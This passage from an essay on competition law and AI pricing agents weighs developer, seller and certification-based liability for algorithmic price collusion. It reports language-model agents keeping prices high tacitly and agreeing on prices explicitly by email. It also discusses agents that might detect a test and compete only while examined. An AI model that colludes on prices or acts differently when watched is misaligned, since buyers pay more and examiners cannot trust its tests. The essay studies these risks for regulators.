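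DLA Piper also cites the Commission's code of practice for these models, which mentions a model's propensity to collude with other AI systems. The firm takes this to suggest that the drafters had anticompetitive arrangements in mind. But the drafters may have meant something else, since AI safety researchers commonly use "collusion" for models that help each other evade human oversight. A developer could still use the same part of its documentation to record how its model sets prices when competing with copies of itself and with other models.

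### Whether the experiments make developers aware

Since Fish and colleagues published their GPT-4 results in 2024, a developer can no longer plausibly claim that high prices set by language-model agents were unforeseeable. But facilitator liability requires an infringement, and most of these experiments involve tacit collusion, which is generally not one.

The vending-machine tests are a bigger problem for developers because the agents explicitly agreed on prices. After the results for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could reasonably foresee that an agent with access to email might propose a cartel on behalf of a paying customer.

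A developer that knows only that some customer's agent might collude is much less involved than AC-Treuhand was. The consultancy knew the producers, attended their meetings and took their money for running the cartel. A developer with many customers doesn't usually know which of them compete, let alone what their agents have agreed, and it gains nothing in particular from a cartel between two of them. It could also cite training and testing its models to resist cartel proposals as evidence that it had not simply accepted the risk.

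A specific complaint would weaken that defence. Suppose a wholesaler sends the developer emails in which two named shops' agents agree on a minimum price, and both agents run on the developer's servers. The developer might be the only company with both sides of the exchange in its logs. If it checked the logs, confirmed the agreement and went on serving both agents unchanged, it would know of an actual infringement and be helping it to continue. The court in AC-Treuhand's case didn't have to decide whether that also shows an intention to contribute. DLA Piper leaves open whether a provider has a duty to filter out anticompetitive conduct before anyone complains.

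Liability based on awareness may discourage developers, like deploying firms, from testing. SCOCAblog raises a similar objection to proposals that would make firms liable when they know, or should know, that an algorithm facilitates collusion. Under the EU test, however, ignorance is no defence if the developer could reasonably have foreseen the infringement and accepted the risk. As outsiders publish more tests of named models, a developer gains less legal protection by not running its own tests. It also loses the chance to fix the model before a customer uses it.

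## Arguments for dividing the responsibility

Under present law, no one is liable when two shops' agents settle at \$1.80 without any contact. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether anyone should be. Some would hold the deploying firm responsible, because it keeps the profit and sees its own market. Others would hold the developer responsible, because only the developer can change the model and it serves many sellers at once. Another proposal is to certify pricing agents before anyone uses them, which would require work from both the developer and the firm. Some would leave the law unchanged, because people may lawfully price in the same way.

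The choice of who is responsible would matter less if deploying firms, without any legal pressure, told their agents to compete. The test market gives a rough idea of whether they would.

### What a seller gives up by competing

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and each earn 33.75 per period. One seller then gives its agent a compliance instruction that works perfectly, so the agent charges the Nash price of 1.473. The table shows how that seller's profit depends on its rival's reaction. In the mild reaction, the rival eventually cuts its price by about a fifth as much, as the GPT-4 agents did under P1 in response to a lasting price cut.

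| Rival's reaction | Rival's price | Complying seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.925 | 36.8 | 11.8 |
| Mild | 1.835 | 34.9 | 14.5 |
| Matches the cut in full | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The seller gains about 3 per period until the rival reacts, and loses 11.45 per period once the rival matches its price. Even if the rival takes ten periods to respond, the losses from three periods at the Nash price exceed the gain. A mild reaction would leave the complying seller slightly ahead, but the rival would have lost more than half of its profit, and its staff would probably intervene.

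A seller that expects its rival to match any price cut does best to stay at 1.925, while one that expects no reaction does best to cut to 1.66, where it earns 41.2. The Nash price of 1.473 would be the best choice if the seller expected its rival to drop to that price anyway, but it has little reason to expect that from a rival that has long charged 1.925. A seller in this position would therefore usually need a reason other than profit to tell its agent to comply.

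Keeping a compliance instruction is easier than adopting one. If both sellers charge 1.473 and one deletes its instruction and raises its price to 1.80, it earns only about 15.5 while its rival's price stays the same. A short trial would persuade it to restore the instruction. The danger is a change that reaches both sellers at once. A vendor that tests two system prompts on whole groups of competing customers and keeps the more profitable one would drop the compliance instruction without anyone intending to collude.

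The threat of damages could supply the missing reason. US law lets successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their loss. At the monopoly price, each seller overcharges its customers by 0.452 on 36.5 units, or about 16.5 per period, so triple damages come to about 49.5. If $\theta$ is the chance that the seller ends up paying, damages outweigh the extra profit when

$$\theta \times 3 \times 16.5 \;>\; 11.45, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta > 0.23 .$$

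That chance has to allow for everything that could go wrong for the plaintiffs, including never noticing the overcharge. To deter sellers from charging 1.60, it has to exceed about 29 per cent, so moderate collusion is harder to deter than the full monopoly price. Where plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, the chance needed to deter the monopoly price is 69 per cent.

Where tacit collusion is lawful, a firm has almost no chance of having to pay damages for it, so tripling them makes no difference. A firm might still add an instruction to prevent collusion because the CMA recommends it, or because its lawyers worry about explicit collusion. Keppo and colleagues, whose instruction cut prices almost to cost, warn that firms may have no incentive to use one and that an authority may be unable to verify it. Voluntary instructions therefore seem most likely to last if a vendor includes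 them by default, before prices have risen.

### Leaving the law as it is

In a 2015 decision that Chen cites, a US federal appeals court said that tacit collusion is not a violation of the Sherman Act "and probably shouldn't be." If a shop owner may watch a competitor's prices and decide that a price war isn't worth it, a stricter rule for software looks arbitrary. Such a rule could also push firms back to human managers or cruder software without necessarily lowering prices.

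In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers from Mila and IBM argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult and unstable. Once software makes it easy, they regard treating tacit collusion by software the same as tacit collusion by people as "regulatory abdication, not neutrality".

That reply depends on people being bad at tacit collusion, and some seem to be quite good at it. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) on human managers. Managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills overestimated the benefit of undercutting, got into more price wars and earned less. An agent that avoids price wars therefore behaves like a skilled manager. But even a small shop that can't afford a skilled manager can rent a language model, so many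 more markets could end up with high prices even if each agent only did what the best managers already do.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues instead that courts allow tacit collusion because they can't see a manager's strategy. Two managers may both charge 1.80 because each expects the other to punish a price cut, or because 1.80 is the competitive price, and the two cases differ only in what the managers are thinking. Judge Breyer wrote of the lack of a "judicially enforceable remedy". Courts therefore prohibit the communication that helps firms collude, which leaves evidence, rather than collusion itself.

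An investigator can give pricing software any price history and see what it does. If Harrington is right about the reason for the old rule, a stricter rule for software isn't arbitrary, because courts can obtain evidence about software that they could never get from a person.

### Prohibiting algorithms by their properties

Harrington proposes banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not the firms using them have an agreement. An investigator could look for a banned property by reading the code or by feeding in data and recording the prices. Reading the code may work for Q-learning, which stores a value for each price in each situation. It won't work for a neural network, so an investigator would have to test a language model by feeding in data and recording the prices.

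In Harrington's simplest example, two firms choose between a high and a low price, and the law bans any algorithm that bases its price on the rival's past prices. Such an algorithm could keep both prices high by threatening to punish the rival for setting a low price. An algorithm that ignores those past prices can't reward or punish the rival, so it can't sustain collusion. Harrington doesn't recommend this rule for real markets, where a seller may need rivals' past prices to estimate its own demand. The aim is instead to ban attempts to influence what rivals charge later. Harrington's first impression is that the legitimate benefits of pricing software, such as better demand estimates and faster adjustment, don't depend on that influence.

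A ban will sometimes catch the wrong algorithms. Harrington measures how well it separates the two kinds with a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{banned} \mid \text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{banned} \mid \text{competitive})}.$$

A test that is much more likely to flag collusive agents than competitive ones can still be a poor basis for punishment if collusion is rare. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of collusive agents and 10 per cent of competitive ones, a ratio of 8. If 50 of 1,000 agents collude, the test flags 40 of them along with 95 competitive agents, so about 70 per cent of the firms punished would have done nothing wrong.

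Harrington suggests finding suitable properties by simulating markets in which algorithms sometimes collude and sometimes compete, identifying properties that appear only when they collude, and rerunning the simulations with those properties forbidden. The experiments with language models have begun the first step and revealed a problem with the second. Retaliation is the obvious property to ban, but the GPT-4 agents retaliated so mildly that a ban on harsh retaliation would miss them.

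Harrington's idea of collusion also covers an agent that keeps its price high because it expects a price cut to start a price war. This description fits the language-model agents better, but it is harder to test. An investigator could tell the agent that the market closes tomorrow, so nobody could retaliate. If the agent then cut its price, the threat of retaliation was probably keeping the price high, whereas a lawful monopolist would have no reason to change its price. But GPT-4 agents barely changed their prices when Fish and colleagues told them to prefer earlier profit. An agent that kept its price high after being told the closing date might therefore not be colluding, or it might just be bad at following instructions.

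Harrington's proposal makes the deploying firm liable and would remove one obstacle to testing. At present, a firm that discovers collusive pricing and continues it has created evidence against itself. With a published test, a firm could show that it complies by checking its pricing regularly. In the US, Harrington would have the FTC enforce the ban as a rule against unfair methods of competition, using a power that the courts restricted in *Ethyl*.

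Chen would start from how firmly an algorithm commits a seller to a strategy, what data it uses, and whether a third party supplies it. Chen thinks starting from collusion is a mistake, because algorithms can raise prices in ways that don't resemble it. Compliance with rules on these features is easier to check than an expectation of retaliation. An authority could, for instance, limit how quickly agents see rivals' prices. The drawback is that honest sellers would also learn of a rival's price cut later and be slower to match it.

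### Gullible algorithms

Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, is more worried about simple software than about clever agents. A gullible algorithm reacts to competitors but can't recognise when a lower price would bring in more profit. In a famous example from 2011, one Amazon bookseller's software set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At one round a day, a \$100 book would pass \$23 million in 52 days, which is roughly what happened before one of the sellers noticed.

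The mistake that priced a book about flies at \$23 million did little harm because nobody would pay that much. If the sellers had set a sensible maximum price, the same rules would have raised prices to that maximum and kept them there, and the sellers might never have noticed. Such rules are common. In 2015, according to Schwartz, about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling items had prices that automatically followed competitors' prices.

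A rival's pricing software can also lead a well-behaved agent to charge the monopoly price. Suppose one seller in the test market uses software that instantly matches its competitor's price, while the other uses an agent that sets the most profitable price today without considering retaliation. When the agent raises its price, the rival's price rises too, so the agent loses only the buyers who give up on both products. A monopolist faces the same trade-off, so the agent ends up at the monopoly price of 1.925. A developer could therefore train its model to ignore future retaliation, and the model could still charge the monopoly price because of the other seller's software.

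For this reason, Schwartz would put the duty on the seller whose software is gullible. The cleverer seller only responds to the market it finds, and a court would struggle to distinguish a price rise that tests demand from one that invites the rival to follow. The user of a matching rule, by contrast, chose a tool with an obvious defect. Schwartz proposes a duty of care, like the duty to secure customers' data, under which users must make sure their software isn't unreasonably gullible. Intent wouldn't matter. The duty would probably need new legislation, and Schwartz suggests that the FTC could enforce it against vendors and online marketplaces as well as sellers, since fixing one marketplace's built-in tool fixes it for thousands of shops.

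Some language-model agents would fail this standard, such as the Gemini agents in Lee's markets that kept charging 3.00 when any of them could have earned more immediately by charging less. But GPT-4 agents account for the fact that a lower price sells more, and hold back partly to avoid a price war. Schwartz treats sophisticated agents that learn to collude as a separate problem, describes it as not yet a practical reality, and leaves it unsolved. The duty would remove the crudest failures and the matching rules that help more capable agents keep prices up, but two capable agents that both charge 1.80 would satisfy it.

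### Making the developer answer

One argument for developer liability is that a developer can change the pricing behaviour of thousands of shops with one update, while each shop would have to discover and fix the problem separately. Chen lists Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two competition lawyers, among those who want regulators to consider extending liability to designers. Harrington quotes Gosselin and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that programmers can "program compliance with the Sherman Act".

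Harrington asks what it would mean for a pricing program to comply with the Act. The Act forbids agreements, so a program complies if it doesn't communicate with its rivals to coordinate prices. An agent that coordinates only through posted prices already complies. Until legislators decide what pricing agents may not do, developers have no legal standard to build into their models.

A deploying firm's share of the blame depends on which model it chose and whether it checked that the model followed its instructions. Critics of developers can also cite a Mila and IBM paper, which concludes that a model's own collusive bias largely overrides the firm's prompt. If so, it would be unfair to blame the firm. That conclusion fits the small DeepSeek model in the study reasonably well, but GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions almost perfectly.

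A developer would also respond to a much smaller risk of liability than a seller would. Suppose the developer had to pay triple damages for both sellers at the monopoly price, about 99 per period, and earned ten cents per period from their use of the model. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying would cancel its revenue. The seller, with 11.45 per period at stake, would need to face a 23 per cent chance before changing its behaviour. A developer facing that risk might improve its model, but it might also ban customers from using the model to set prices, including customers whose agents would have competed. Small sellers would lose a useful tool, while large ones could build their own on open models.

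The law could give developers a narrower duty to test how their models set prices and publish the results, without making them pay for every overcharge. Developers wouldn't need to know any customer's market to run these tests, and a vendor could use the results to choose between models. But publication alone may not lower prices, because a seller could use the same results to pick the most profitable model.

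### Certification before use

The Mila and IBM researchers want reasoning agents to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. They would presume that such agents collude and require the deploying firm to prove otherwise. In practice, the firm couldn't prove this alone, because certification would depend on the developer's model and, in many cases, on a vendor's prompt.

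They leave the full design to others but set out four principles:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
- Examiners score the prices and profits an agent achieves, and ignore its stated intentions and reasoning.
- The agent faces varied opponents, including copies of itself and programs already known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template. Adding a system prompt, fine-tuning the model or altering its activations voids it, much as a home-made modification voids a product's safety certificate.

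Examiners need both the price and profit scores because overpricing can also lower profit. With the cartel definition in its prompt, the small DeepSeek model charged more than the monopoly price, but its profit gain was only 0.013, which looks like nearly perfect competition. The researchers therefore require both prices near the Nash level and no extra profit.

The scoring rule doesn't fit the varied opponents well, though. Against a program that always charges 1.925, the most competitive response is 1.66. An agent that charges that price earns 41.2, a profit gain of 1.65, and would fail a test that requires Nash prices and profits. Examiners would have to compare the agent's price with the best one-period price against each opponent, which they can calculate in a simulation because they know the demand formula.

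Testing wouldn't have to be very expensive. Judging by how much the small DeepSeek model's results varied over 20 runs, examiners would need about 45 runs against each opponent to measure its average price to within a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. A vendor could afford that, but a single shop might find it a nuisance, particularly if it had to repeat the tests after every model update.

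The fixed prompt may be harder to work with, because a shop may want to tell its agent about a clearance sale or a perishable product. But a certificate that allowed free editing would guarantee little, since small changes in wording moved prices so much in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. A template could have slots for costs, stock and dates, and keep the goal and the strategy advice locked. It would also have to fix how the software presents past prices, because the presentation made a large difference in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues even when the model stayed the same.

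The researchers also distinguish a narrow certificate, which covers one product, prompt, price scale and region, from a broad one, which covers a model in many uses. Narrow certificates are more reliable but require more paperwork. A broad one would suit the developer of a general-purpose model, if competitive behaviour in the test carried over to other markets.

It is uncertain whether an agent that competes in a simulated market will also compete in a real one. Critics say that simple simulated markets exaggerate collusion. Researchers who use them answer that real markets often make collusion easier, because sellers face the same competitors and the same seasonal demand year after year. If the researchers are right, an agent could compete in the simulation, earn its certificate and then collude in a real market. Examiners would need test markets with those features too.

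An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The researchers compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A pricing agent might compete during a test and collude afterwards, and its written reasoning might show no sign that it had noticed the test. They suggest using probes, tools that read a model's activations, to estimate whether it treats the situation as a test, and then steering it towards treating the situation as real. For a closed model, only the developer can provide access to the activations. Examiners could also build tests from real shops' past records, which would look much more like ordinary work to the agent than a textbook market does.

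The researchers argue that authorities can punish collusion later only if the offence is visible, so they reject the complaint that certification is premature and that authorities should watch the market first. The damages calculation supports them, since an authority that can't prove tacit collusion can't raise the chance that a firm pays damages to anywhere near 23 per cent. Certification moves the decision to a point where someone knows the competitive price. Enforcement is still needed, because an inspector has to check that the shop runs the prompt that passed.

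### One developer, many rivals

Any plan that relies on developers, vendors or common certificates could make competing agents more alike. Schwartz considers this objection to the duty of care, since small sellers who can't build a discerning algorithm would buy one from a shared supplier. Schwartz replies that online sellers already mostly use their marketplace's tools, and that the risk of a tipping point is speculative.

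The experiments give the objection some support. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers differed in patience or data, and they suggest that regulators could encourage rivals to use different kinds of algorithm. In Lee's markets, four sellers using models from four different developers kept almost none of the extra profit. However, these experiments tested the effect of similarity among agents that tend to price high. Two identical agents can also both charge the competitive price of 1.473, and GPT-5.4 agents that shared a compliance instruction did almost exactly that.

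Shared mistakes are a more serious worry. Suppose a developer trains its model to charge the best one-period price, but the model uses a μ of 0.30 when the true value is 0.25, so it underestimates how readily buyers switch. The table shows where prices settle when one seller uses this flawed model and the other uses a correct one, and when both use the flawed model.

| Sellers with the flawed model | Prices | Profits | Price index |
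|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 and 1.473 | 22.3 and 22.3 | 0 |
| One | 1.531 and 1.498 | 23.1 and 24.8 | 0.09 |
| Both | 1.557 and 1.557 | 25.7 and 25.7 | 0.18 |

Sharing the flawed model doubles the overcharge. If the sellers had bought from different developers, the second model's error might have gone in the opposite direction and roughly cancelled the first's. Neither seller would complain about the shared error, because both earn more than they would with a correct model. Still, a price index of 0.18 is well below the 0.48 that GPT-4 agents reached even with a reminder about undercutting. Buyers would be better off if sellers shared a competitive rule with a moderate error than if they shared a tendency to avoid price wars.

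Rivals that rent the same model already share its pricing tendencies, such as the fixed opening prices of Lee's Gemini and Claude agents, so developers would not create variety by declining to set a pricing rule. Outsiders can at least test a deliberate rule. If certification assessed the resulting prices instead of requiring one approved design, several developers could pass with different models, which are less likely to make the same errors.
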